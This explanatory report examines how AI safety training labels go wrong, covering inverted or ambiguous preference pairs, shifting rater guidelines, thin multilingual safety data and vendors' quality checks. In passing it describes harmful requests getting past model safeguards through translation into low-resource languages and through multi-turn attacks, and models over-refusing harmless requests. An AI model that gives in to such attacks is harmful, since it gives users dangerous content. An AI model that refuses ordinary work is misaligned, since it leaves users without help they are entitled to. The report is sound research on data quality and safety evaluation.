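Several of the most contested WildGuard items involve fiction. In one, a self-described novelist asks how the US Department of Homeland Security protects critical infrastructure. The response declines to give specifics but lists general measures such as access control and intrusion detection. The dataset's label is "safe", but a rater could defend either label. In another, the user imagines a world without privacy laws and asks for a story about a celebrity's private trainer. The model refuses in one line, and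 the dataset labels that refusal unsafe. This label makes sense only if it describes the request, or if whoever assigned it misread the task.

The raters in these examples were language models. Their basic instruction was to answer "safe" or "unsafe", apparently without a definition of either, so the examples show what happens with almost no guideline. A detailed guideline would presumably settle some of these cases, such as whether helping someone cheat at school counts as harm.

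### "Safer" is not the same as "safe"

A label that correctly answers the rater's question can still be wrong for a later use. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) wanted DPO pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. They started with 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from the single-turn part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public "helpful and harmless" dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged every response and classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs (11.8%) met both requirements.

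The paper describes the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted", but its figures support a milder conclusion. The first row of the table gives the published share of pairs kept, and the other rows are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| GPT-4o-mini's verdict on the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
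| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the last row contains inverted pairs. In most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs both responses were harmful, so a rater who correctly chose the safer one still chose a harmful one. When the judge found exactly one response safe, raters had chosen it about 98% of the time, a good result that is easy to miss from the headline figure alone.

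HH-RLHF has the opposite problem. Many of its comparisons concern helpfulness, and in most pairs neither response is dangerous, so "rejected" often means only less helpful. In one example, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. Neither gives the address, and someone judging helpfulness might well prefer the willing tone. Training on this pair as safety data teaches a model that agreeing is safer than refusing.

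Most of the discarded pairs therefore reflect how the datasets' creators specified the task and how other people reused the answers, but some are real mistakes. In Kumar and colleagues' example from PKU-SafeRLHF, a user wants to hide a license plate to steal gas. The chosen response recommends putting the plate in the trunk, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would help. The rejected response looks safer, so the rater seems to have chosen wrongly under either wording. HH-RLHF also contains ordinary labeling errors, which a later section covers.

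A reward model can still learn from the discarded pairs, in which both responses are harmful, that one response is worse than the other. The pairs become a problem when a developer assumes that "chosen" means "acceptable", and a buyer could make the same assumption about a vendor's data. To prevent this mistake, a project can ask annotators whether each response is safe as well as which is safer. PKU-SafeRLHF also includes harm labels for individual answers, so its users don't have to rely on the comparison alone.

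### How far to trust the judge

Kumar and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's safety judgments against human labels on 200 responses, half of which the model had rated safe and half unsafe. Two of the researchers labeled the responses without seeing the model's ratings, then settled their disagreements. The model's ratings matched the final labels on 93% of the responses. By those labels, 13 of the 100 responses it had rated safe were harmful, and one of the 100 it had rated unsafe was safe.

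If the judge made errors at the same rates on the preference pairs, the share of unsafe chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF would rise from 82% to about 84%, and the share of safe rejected responses in HH-RLHF would fall from 87% to about 76%. The general finding would hold for both datasets, but roughly 1,400 of the 10,931 pairs that passed the filter would still have a harmful chosen response.

These corrections are rough because the test used models' replies to harmful benchmark prompts, not responses from the two datasets. HH-RLHF contains many ordinary requests, for which a "safe" verdict is more likely to be right.

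The percentages also depend on what counts as unsafe. The judge's policy covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment, so a broader policy would probably flag more responses. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, matched the human labels on only 82% of the 200 responses when given the same rubric. It may have made more mistakes, or it may have interpreted the rubric differently, as human raters do. Filtering a dataset with one judge makes the labels more consistent because they all follow that judge's interpretation. To find out how much the results depend on the choice of judge, a buyer can run two judges and have policy staff read a sample of the pairs on which they disagree.

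### A hotline for one country

When labelling instructions leave out something important, raters may favor flawed responses. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from one of OpenAI's experiments, in which raters ranked responses to users who had written about self-harm. Some favored responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped people in other regions.

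The raters had a sensible reason for their choice. In a single conversation that doesn't show where the user lives, a response with a phone number looks more caring than one without. Only someone thinking about all of the product's users would see the problem, and that was the job of whoever wrote the guideline.

A better rule might be to prefer responses that ask where the user is or explain how to find a local service. But the new rule wouldn't repair the existing data, because a basic preference pair doesn't record why a response won. Mu and colleagues note that fixing such problems often means relabeling or collecting new data, which is slow and expensive. Their case shows how the error arises, but they don't report how many raters favored the US number, so we can't tell how common it is.

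They make the same complaint about AI feedback, because a model told to "choose the response that is less harmful" has to decide for itself what harm is, just as a person would.

### Rules that change during a project

A guideline that is clear at any given time can still produce contradictory data if it changes. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces in full the September 2025 Guardian investigation that Tangermann summarized. In it, Rachael Sawyer, who rates Google's AI products for GlobalLogic, said the model was previously not allowed to use racial slurs at all. From February 2025, it could repeat a slur if the user had typed it first.

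A GlobalLogic document that raters received in April, seen by the Guardian, applied the same principle to harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore and lies. It was no longer a safety violation for the model to repeat such content from the user, but it was still a violation for the model to generate it.

Google replied that its AI policies on hate speech had not changed, but in December 2024 it had added an exception to its prohibited use policy for cases "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", such as education or art. A company's working instructions can change while its public policy stays the same, so the document is better evidence of what raters had to do than Google's statement is.

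Suppose a user pastes in an abusive message and asks what a slur in it means, and the response quotes the word. A rater who followed the rules would have marked the response unsafe in January and acceptable in March. If the buyer merges the batches from both months, the training set contains opposite labels for the same behavior. The vendor won't see this conflict in its agreement scores if it compares only raters who worked in the same month.

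The new rule may be better than the old one, which penalized a model for quoting a word to explain it. The danger is mixing labels from before and after the change.

Dates alone may not separate labels made under the old and new guidelines, because raters don't all switch on the same day. Another GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that guidelines changed too fast to apply consistently. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who also worked there, said she first heard there was no time limit and days later heard the opposite. Two months later, a supervisor asked her to "just get the numbers done". When instructions conflict like this, some raters will follow the latest one, while others will keep following an earlier one that they understood.

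### Asking separate questions

One remedy is to ask raters to judge safety and helpfulness separately. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the conflict between the two with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns of the legal risks, while the other gives a complete and well-organized answer. Raters can easily tell which is safer and which follows the request more fully. But if the form asks only which is better, each rater has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

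Their crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any. They then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For comparison, the researchers also collected a single overall preference on responses from the first round of the project.

| | Agreement between crowdworkers | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
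| Helpfulness, asked separately | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Safety, asked separately | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| One combined question | 61.65% | 0.23 |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that raters chose equally often between two options, and so would agree on half of the pairs by chance. By that measure, separate questions improved agreement considerably, although it remained modest. The researchers also inspected 10% of the work, and approved at least 90% of what they inspected when the questions were separate and less than 80% when they were combined into one.

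The comparison didn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the harm checklist may also have made people think more carefully before ranking the responses. Separate questions also can't settle the case of the novelist, where all three raters were thinking only about safety. But they do let the company, rather than individual raters, decide how to balance safety and helpfulness, and the company can then adjust that balance without buying new labels.

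Rating scales need to be defined as carefully as questions are worded. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) had four experienced raters score safety and helpfulness separately. It describes the safety scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 0 to 5 in another, with 0 meaning "completely unsafe" and 1 "mostly unsafe". This may be a slip in the write-up. But if raters saw both versions, a rater using the 1-to-5 scale would have given the worst responses a 1, the same score that a rater using the 0-to-5 scale gave to somewhat better ones.

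### Smaller questions

Mu and colleagues split OpenAI's policy into small statements that are either true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Rules written in advance then combine the results into a ranking, so nobody has to decide what "safer" means while labelling. For a request the model should refuse, a response ranks highest if it refuses without judging the user, lower if it refuses but is judgmental, and lowest if it complies.

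Language models answered these questions in OpenAI's system. The largest matched the researchers' labels 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%. The researchers had adjusted the instructions by hand using the same 518 labeled responses, so accuracy on new responses could be lower.

The chatbot trained with the rule-based system had an F1 score, which combined safety and usefulness, of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety data and 95.8 for one trained only for helpfulness. The human safety data made its model refuse so many harmless requests that it scored lower than the model trained with no safety preference data.

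The result supports precise rules but doesn't show that human raters would do as well with them, because OpenAI replaced the people and changed the training method at the same time. To test the wording alone, OpenAI would have needed to give the same raters either the full policy or the small questions and keep everything else unchanged.

Small questions can also contain ambiguous words. Raters could answer "Does the response contain a usable method?" for the novelist's scene, but they might disagree about whether naming a plant's weakest check counts as a method. The disagreement would at least be limited to that word, and an example or two in the guideline might resolve it.

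### Finding the unclear sentence early

Some ambiguities surface only if raters can report them. Dai and colleagues let crowdworkers mark pairs as invalid, and an "unclear" option would similarly let raters flag ambiguous guidelines. The rater who thought the two responses about the water supply were equally safe could have chosen it instead of guessing.

Google stopped letting raters skip Gemini prompts outside their expertise. A company may fear that raters will skip tasks or answer "unclear" to avoid hard work. It can reduce that risk by paying the same for an "unclear" answer and asking raters which sentence confused them.

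A pilot round, in which several raters label a small set before the main project begins, catches common problems with little effort. If a gap in the guideline affects 5% of items, a random pilot of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one affected item. If the gap affects 0.5%, the chance is only 39%, so policy staff should add borderline cases by hand. They should also label the pilot items themselves, because comparing raters with each other won't reveal a sentence they all misread the same way.

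Vendors can easily destroy evidence of disagreement by making raters agree. A Guardian article reproduced by Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, describes "consensus meetings" for GlobalLogic raters whose scores differed. One worker said the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. According to the article, researchers say such collaboration can improve accuracy. But Casilli told the newspaper that people with greater motivation or "stronger cultural capital", such as a better education, may sway the group. If the vendor saves the original answers, policy staff can still see which items raters disagreed on.

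Every label should also carry the version number of the guideline the rater used. When the rule on slurs changes, the buyer can find the older labels on quoted slurs and pay to redo only those. The arguments for version numbers and an "unclear" option are practical, since neither Dai and colleagues nor Mu and colleagues measured how much they improve the labels.

### Consistent labels from a bad rule

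A strict rule replaces many raters' judgments with one writer's, and the writer can be wrong. If OpenAI had responded to the self-harm rankings by telling raters to prefer any response that included the US hotline, raters would have agreed more often, but the data would have become worse for users outside the US. Mu and colleagues don't address how to design a good policy and assume that the right people have already agreed on one.

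OpenAI's example of an ideal refusal for many requests is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Earlier research found that people generally prefer refusals that give a reason and offer an alternative. Raters who followed the guideline perfectly could therefore mark down the refusals users like best. OpenAI may have good reasons for brevity, such as avoiding lectures, but high agreement between raters wouldn't show whether brevity was the right choice.

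The rule that lets a model repeat slurs the user typed first raises a similar difficulty. Any rater can check who typed a word first, so raters will probably apply the rule consistently, but a user can get harassing text by pasting in some of it. Google's public exception for content whose benefits outweigh its harms is closer to what most people care about, but a rater who sees only the conversation often can't tell whether the user is a teacher or a bully.

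Companies that want consistent labels often choose the rule that is easier to check. They can limit the damage by having a few raters judge a sample of responses without using the rule. If those raters repeatedly object to the same kind of label, the policy staff should review the rule before retraining the raters. Some objections will come from differences in values, which clearer wording can't remove.

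## Is safety data worse in languages other than English?

Safety data is much scarcer in other languages than in English, but it isn't always worse. Quality varies widely between datasets in the same language, and most dataset creators don't report it. The evidence comes from public datasets, literature reviews and experiments. Vendors managed the raters for one large public dataset, but its creators removed unsafe prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about the safety data that AI companies buy.

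### How much data there is

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap between English and other languages, including widely used ones. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were only in English.

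Languages with little digital text (low-resource languages) have the least safety data, even though some have many speakers. Bengali, for example, has about 230 million. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) found that 7 of 27 safety benchmarks focused on such languages, compared with 9 of the 10 tests of general ability they examined. The general tests show that researchers can find speakers to write and check tests in these languages. But Mustafa and Wu chose those ten partly as models of good practice, so the comparison probably overstates the difference.

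A dataset can cover many languages but have little data in some of them. The multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset from Nvidia, has 8,063 preference pairs in 13 languages. Chinese accounts for 30.2% of the pairs and Indonesian for 2.1%, or about 170.

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 datasets separately. None of the datasets had self-harm data in Hausa, one of the largest languages in Africa. Swahili appeared to have more data than it did, because four datasets drew on the same pool of tweets.

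These counts are a weak guide to quality, which depends more on how people made the data than on how many records a language has.

### Translating English data

The cheapest way to add a language is to run an English dataset through translation software and copy each label across. If the software turns an English slur into a neutral name for the same group, the text becomes harmless but keeps the label "harmful". A classifier trained on enough such records may learn to block any mention of the group.

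Even a perfect translation covers only the dangers that the English writers thought of. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites tests in which a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. An American who writes prompts about household poisons is unlikely to have heard of those products.

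*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measured translation errors more thoroughly than most studies. Its training set has 1.91 million records in 17 languages, about three-quarters of them machine-translated from English. To compare translation models, the researchers had GPT-4o grade translations of 1,725 test items in each of ten languages. The table gives results for four of these languages, using the translation model the researchers chose for each.

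| Language | Prompts graded "bad" | Responses graded "bad" | Responses graded entirely correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 9.4% | 10.1% | 48% |
| Korean | 6.3% | 5.9% | 41% |
| French | 2.7% | 4.7% | 28% |
| Hindi | 4.0% | 1.6% | 75% |

The Hindi responses were better than the French ones, although French has far more text online. The choice of translation model mattered more than the language. The model that translated the French wasn't built for Hindi, and when it was used to translate prompts into Hindi, GPT-4o graded 98% of them "bad".

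The researchers also recruited 191 people on Prolific to check 50 items in each of 16 languages, with three people per item. Each person scored the translation from 0 to 100, then marked both the English original and the translation as harmful or safe. The average translation score was 81, and the lowest was 76, for Japanese. Averaging the results for each language gives a Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, of about 0.41 for both the English originals and the translations (the paper's text gives 0.46). Translation therefore doesn't explain the low agreement, since the same people disagreed just as much about the English.

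The majority's labels for the English and translated versions nearly always matched, which Kumar, Jain and colleagues take as a sign that the translations preserved the original intent. But the raters saw both versions, so someone who couldn't read Thai could have judged the English and repeated the answer. The raters' backgrounds give some reason to suspect this. Raters worked in sets of ten items, and Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai together required 75 sets, but only 10 of the raters described themselves as Asian. Ethnicity doesn't determine which languages someone reads, and some people rated in several languages, but many of these judgments may have come from non-native speakers.

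Translation can be more careful than this. For XSafety, a set of 28,000 prompts in ten languages, professionals proofread the machine translations twice. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that over 99% of a random 10% sample then passed inspection. This is good evidence that the translations were faithful, but it doesn't show that a Bengali speaker would ask for help with a crime in those words.

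Experiments give mixed results on how much harm translation does. Lemofouet and colleagues write that LionGuard 2, a content filter for Singapore, performed worse when its developers trained it on naive translations. They also describe research in which translating a message into English and then checking it for toxicity worked better than a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. In the PolyGuard experiments, adding 430,000 natural conversations to the translated data raised one model's average score on outside multilingual tests only from 74.6 to 74.9. But those tests were also largely translated from English, so a model could miss local expressions with little effect on its score.

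### Writing and rating in the language itself

Native speakers can include harms that a translated dataset leaves out. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) describes the Aya red-teaming dataset, for which paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino, wrote harmful prompts and translated them into English. They also labeled each harm "global" if people anywhere would recognize it, or "local" if understanding it takes knowledge of the culture or history. A buyer can use the local prompts to see which harms an English dataset would miss.

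Local data also has weaknesses. Nearly all the native Hausa and Swahili material in the audit by Onuoha and colleagues came from Twitter, and the Hausa harm labels covered only hate speech and harassment. One corpus that researchers reused as safety data was built to study sentiment, and its creators had deleted offensive posts. Native speakers can also misjudge the language of people from another region or class, for example by marking an ordinary dialect word as abusive.

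Only 6 of the 25 language samples in the audit came with a published figure for agreement between raters in that language.

| Dataset | Language | What people labeled | Agreement beyond chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AfriHate | Hausa | Hateful, abusive or neutral | 0.75 |
| AfriSenti | Hausa | Sentiment | 0.66 |
| AfriHate | Swahili | Hateful, abusive or neutral | 0.55 |
| Political hate speech | Swahili | Hate speech | 0.44, rising to 0.55 |
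| PolyGuard | French | Harmful or safe | About 0.47 |
| XtremeSpeech | Swahili (Kenya) | Derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous | 0.13 |

The datasets used different labels and statistics, so the table can't be used to rank the languages. It does show that raters in a low-resource language can agree well. The 0.13 came from local fact-checkers the project chose for their knowledge of the community. Onuoha and colleagues think the three categories, designed for comparing countries, didn't match a distinction Kenyans make. That is plausible, but the figure is weak evidence about Swahili in particular, because only about 8% of the passages were purely in Swahili.

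*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare view of vendors' work. The researchers hired raters through Scale AI for the general questions and through the vendor Translated for the multilingual ones, which required fluency. Three to five people scored each pair of responses from −3 to 3, depending on which one they preferred and how strongly. After the researchers removed outliers and pairs with large disagreements, agreement between raters (weighted kappa) was 0.896 for the general questions and 0.857 for the multilingual ones.

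The multilingual raters look slightly less reliable, but the gap probably comes from the statistic. Weighted kappa compares the squared difference between two raters' scores with the difference expected by chance. Translated's raters gave milder scores, so their scores would have been closer together even by chance, and differences of the same size lower kappa more. The typical squared difference can be estimated from kappa and the standard deviation (SD) of the scores:

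squared difference ≈ (1 − kappa) × 2 × SD²

general: 0.104 × 2 × 2.042² ≈ 0.87

multilingual: 0.143 × 2 × 1.700² ≈ 0.83

The two groups therefore disagreed by about the same amount. The calculation is rough because the published standard deviations describe each pair's combined score instead of individual ratings. It also averages over 13 languages, so a weak group of raters in one of the smaller languages could go unnoticed.

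### Having a model generate the data

Developers can also ask a language model to write prompts, conversations or refusals, either directly in the target language or in English for translation. The best-known example whose error was measured is UbuntuGuard, a 2026 safety dataset for ten African languages. Experts wrote questions in English, and language models turned these into safety policies and into conversations that followed or broke the policies. Software then translated everything. For each language, one native speaker checked 20 sampled pairs, and an automatic metric scored the translations. The lowest acceptable score was 70.

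| | Hausa | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policies | 66.37 | 93.30 |
| Conversations | 93.31 | 96.99 |

Onuoha and colleagues point out that the Hausa policies failed the dataset's own test but stayed in the release. Software can evidently translate Hausa conversations well, so the problem seems to be the policies' formal language.

A mistranslated policy can make a record's label wrong even if the conversation has no errors. Suppose an English policy says that an assistant may not recommend a herbal remedy to a pregnant woman "unless a nurse has approved it", and the Hausa version drops the exception. In the conversation, a nurse has approved the remedy and the assistant recommends it. The label, copied from English, is "safe", but the answer violates the Hausa policy. A model trained on many records like this learns that it can ignore the policy.

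This example is invented, and a low score doesn't prove that any label is wrong. The metric may also be less accurate for Hausa legal prose than for chat. The human check was inconclusive too, because a validator who read 20 pairs would have a 12% chance of seeing no serious errors even if one translation in ten had one.

Refusals written by a model can also be too vague to learn from. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained open models to imitate refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini in several languages. Some of the refusals were ambiguous, and training on the unfiltered set made attacks succeed up to 16.6 percentage points more often. Removing the ambiguous refusals reduced this increase.

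Generated data can still be better than translated data if people check it. CultureGuard used models to adapt safety records to local cultures, filtered the results with a classifier and had native speakers validate them. A classifier trained on the resulting 386,000 records in nine languages outperformed ones trained on translated English data.

### Why checking is harder

A vendor can find many people to review English labels, but may have only a handful of qualified reviewers for Hausa. These reviewers probably know each other, trained together or speak the same dialect, so a second review is less independent than it looks. It also exposes another person to abusive content, and at least one project in the audit limited repeated rating for this reason.

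Reviewers who can't read the language need something in English to check. Wang and colleagues asked their raters to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words, and the Aya writers supplied English translations. Reviewers can catch careless work this way, but they can't tell whether the justification or translation matches the original.

Machine translation is especially easy to hide from a reviewer who checks prompts by translating them back into English. A worker paid to write prompts in Hausa can write them in English and paste in a translation, and the reviewer will get clean sentences with the expected meaning. Genuine Hausa full of slang may come back garbled, so the reviewer might reject the better work. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) used back-translation to check prompts that Google Translate had produced, and found that their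 meaning was well preserved. Back-translation is a reasonable way to check meaning, but it can't show that the wording is natural.

Public datasets have the same problem. Onuoha and colleagues found that TukaBench, a benchmark others had described as natively written, began as English prompts that were machine-translated and then corrected by speakers. Its public release also had 300 Hausa items instead of the 986 in the paper. Rented accounts add to the uncertainty, since the person using one may not speak the language well.

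Language models can review data when human reviewers are scarce, but they are least reliable in the languages where the shortage is worst. An automated judge agreed with human reviewers on only 69.4% of Hausa items in TukaBench. In a joint exercise by several governments' AI safety institutes, automated and human assessments differed most in Swahili, Telugu and Hindi.

### Safety gaps in recent models

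In 2023, a harmful request translated into a low-resource language got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. Developers have since closed much of this gap. Onuoha and colleagues cite tests by Marx and Dunaiski in which commercial models from 2026 mostly resisted single translated requests. Attacks spread over several turns still produced harmful responses in roughly 42% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the low-resource language.

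Onuoha and colleagues note that datasets for Hausa and Swahili contain very few long conversations, and that data is scarcest where the attacks still work. Better data might help, but long conversations can weaken a model's safeguards in English too. Without an English rate from the same tests, the rates of 42% to 71% don't measure a gap between languages.

In S-Eval, a 2025 benchmark cited by Mustafa and Wu, safety scores were 55.85% in Chinese and 46.15% in Swahili. On LSR, another benchmark, models refused about 90% of harmful English prompts but only about 40% of the Hausa versions. LSR used 14 prompts per language, written by one person without review by another native speaker, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

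*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that models write so erratically in weakly supported languages that tests can count bad grammar as unsafe behavior. Counting refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. On a benchmark for 12 South Asian languages, requiring answers in a fixed format increased refusals without preventing attacks from succeeding.

### Poor data, thin pretraining or weak transfer?

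A model may behave less safely in Hausa than in English because its Hausa safety data is poor. It may also have seen too little Hausa in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, to understand what the user wants. Or it may understand the request but fail to apply the refusals it learned in English, a problem researchers call weak transfer. Better Hausa safety data would help most with the first problem and least with the second.

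*The Language Barrier* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers translated Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset into several languages and trained a model on each version. Training in high-resource languages made the model less harmful, while training in low-resource ones had little or no effect. Since the versions had the same content, the likely explanation is that the model hadn't learned the low-resource languages well enough in pretraining to learn from the data. But the translations into those languages may also have been worse, so the experiment doesn't fully rule out poor data as a cause.

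Transfer better explains results in which researchers improved safety without new training data. Liang, Wang and Wang, whose work Lemofouet and colleagues review, identified a small subset of a model's weights that carries its safety behavior and adjusted those weights with a direct calculation. Attacks in low-resource languages then succeeded less often, and the model's general reasoning barely changed. The adjustment would have helped little if the model couldn't understand the requests. The title of *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* makes a similar claim, that models register the harm in a request but don't act on it.

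*MPO* (2025) translated 100 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and measured how strongly three models favored the safer response in each language. The preference was weaker in lower-resource languages. Poor understanding, weak transfer and bad translations would all produce this result. As the previous section explained, many of the pairs also contain two harmful responses, so a weak preference isn't always a sign of danger.

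In a study that Lemofouet and colleagues review, Paul and colleagues isolated the effect of data quality in Hindi by keeping the model and language the same and changing only the data. They translated preference data with a large language model and filtered out the poor translations. Training on 40,000 filtered records worked as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones, or better. This is the clearest evidence that bad translations waste training data, although the experiment covered preference data in general, not safety data specifically.

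Kumar, Jain and colleagues got mixed results when they removed low-quality translations from the PolyGuard training set. One of their two safety classifiers improved, but the other got worse on most tests. They suggest that the second had benefited from training on clumsy text because the tests also contained it.

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main bottleneck. That fits Hausa better than Hindi or French, which models already handle well enough for cleaner safety data to make a difference. Upadhayay and Behzadan found that teaching a model a new language can weaken its existing safeguards even when all of the training data is harmless. So if a model becomes less safe after training on a vendor's Hausa data, the company can't assume that the labels were wrong.

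## What do vendors' quality controls catch and miss?

Vendors' controls usually catch raters who click at random or don't read the task. They are much worse at catching mistakes that many raters share, and some controls reward those mistakes. Vendors publish little about how well their controls work, so most of the evidence comes from academic datasets, experiments with crowdworkers and simulations.

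Academic projects often say little about their controls either. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, just over half of which used human annotators. Of those, 18% reported an entry test, 18% reported training, 9% reported gold items and 13% reported removing raters. Other projects may have used these controls without mentioning them. Klie and colleagues also note that few studies have measured how much each control improves quality.

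### Identity checks

A vendor first checks that a new rater is a real person who hasn't already joined under another name. Prolific, for example, advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025). Such checks should stop the simplest fraud, one person opening many accounts. Xu and Malkin found closely related internet addresses on Mechanical Turk but not among their Prolific participants. This fits Prolific's claim, although the platforms differ in other ways too.

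An identity check doesn't stop people from renting out or selling their accounts afterwards. Besides the rented Outlier accounts, there is a trade in Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. A verified person can also hand the work to a chatbot, as about a third of Prolific workers appeared to do in the 2023 summarizing experiment.

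### Entry tests

Applicants then label some examples, and the vendor compares their answers with known ones or has an expert grade them. Eight people took such a test for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a project on hate speech in German TikTok comments. The test included three instructed checks, which tell the reader which answer to select. With only three checks, missing one put a person below the 80% pass mark, and one person had to leave for this reason.

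Applicants can pass a screening test by sharing answers, asking a chatbot or having someone else take it. Even if they pass honestly, the result shows only what they can do when they know someone is checking, so it is a poor predictor of how carefully they will work hundreds of tasks later.

Some clients instead accept only workers whose past clients approved nearly all of their work. Klie and colleagues cite research that found no clear relation between such filters and quality. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check designed to be easy, even though the researchers had screened participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuited to judging long texts when the judgment is partly subjective. Much preference rating also involves such judgments.

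### Training

Training lets raters ask about the guideline and correct misunderstandings before their labels count. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected a preference dataset through a vendor. Raters explained each choice during a training phase, and the researchers audited the explanations.

Klie and colleagues describe an analysis of earlier studies in which more intensive training was associated with higher agreement between raters. That is good evidence that training makes raters more consistent, but it doesn't show that their labels are right. A trainer who misreads the cleaning-products guideline as forbidding any mention of toxic gas will pass the mistake on to raters who might have read the guideline correctly on their own.

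Raters keep learning after training ends, so their early labels may not match their later ones. A vendor that wants consistent data may have to redo each rater's first batch.

### Gold items

Once the real work begins, the vendor can add gold items. Instructed checks are the easiest kind to make. *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, a 2026 study of posts about well-being, put three in every bundle of 30 posts and discarded the bundle if a participant failed two. *Play Favorites* (2025) planted ruined answers that deserved low scores, such as replies to a different prompt or sentences with the words in reverse order. Both kinds catch people who don't read, but someone who only skims can pass them.

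Gold items are better at identifying good raters when they look like ordinary work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of gold item, ordinary preference pairs and instructed checks, on 90 Prolific raters who were labeling preference pairs. For each kind, they compared raters who got every gold item right with raters who missed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the remaining pairs was larger when the gold items were ordinary preference pairs.

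Liu and colleagues selected suitable pairs by keeping those where a reward model was most confident about which response people would prefer. On most of the six public datasets they examined, the model's predictions matched the human labels for over 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

But pairs with certain answers are usually the easy ones. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference data often has no correct label at all. Schroeder and colleagues, in their experiment on AI suggestions, likewise chose check questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed. A rater can answer such questions perfectly and still do badly on the novelist's poisoning scene. A reward model can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer. If it has learned to score refusals too highly, it may select gold items whose "correct" answer is an unnecessary refusal, and the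 vendor will then penalize raters who follow the policy. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts check the selected items, which would reduce this risk.

The mix of answers matters as much as their difficulty. Suppose a vendor uses ten yes-or-no gold items and requires eight correct answers. A random guesser has 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, of which 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 contain at least eight right ones. The guesser therefore passes 5.5% of the time. Now suppose that each gold item has a 90% chance of being safe. A rater who answers "safe" every time passes whenever at least eight of the ten items are safe:

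45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 93%

| Rater | Chance of passing with 10 items, 8 needed | Chance of passing with 50 items, 40 needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses at random | 5.5% | Nearly zero |
| Always answers "safe" | 93% | 99% |
| Reads carefully, right 90% of the time | 93% | 99% |
| Reads carefully, right 80% of the time | 68% | 58% |

A longer test makes a rater who guesses less likely to pass, but one who always answers "safe" more likely to. The vendor can fix this by using equal numbers of safe and harmful gold items, so that always answering "safe" gets only half of them right. But if harmful items are rare in the real work, raters may recognize the harmful gold items as tests. Guessing can also defeat entry tests. If the ten-item test is used for entry, someone who guesses through it on ten different accounts has a 43% chance of getting at least one accepted.

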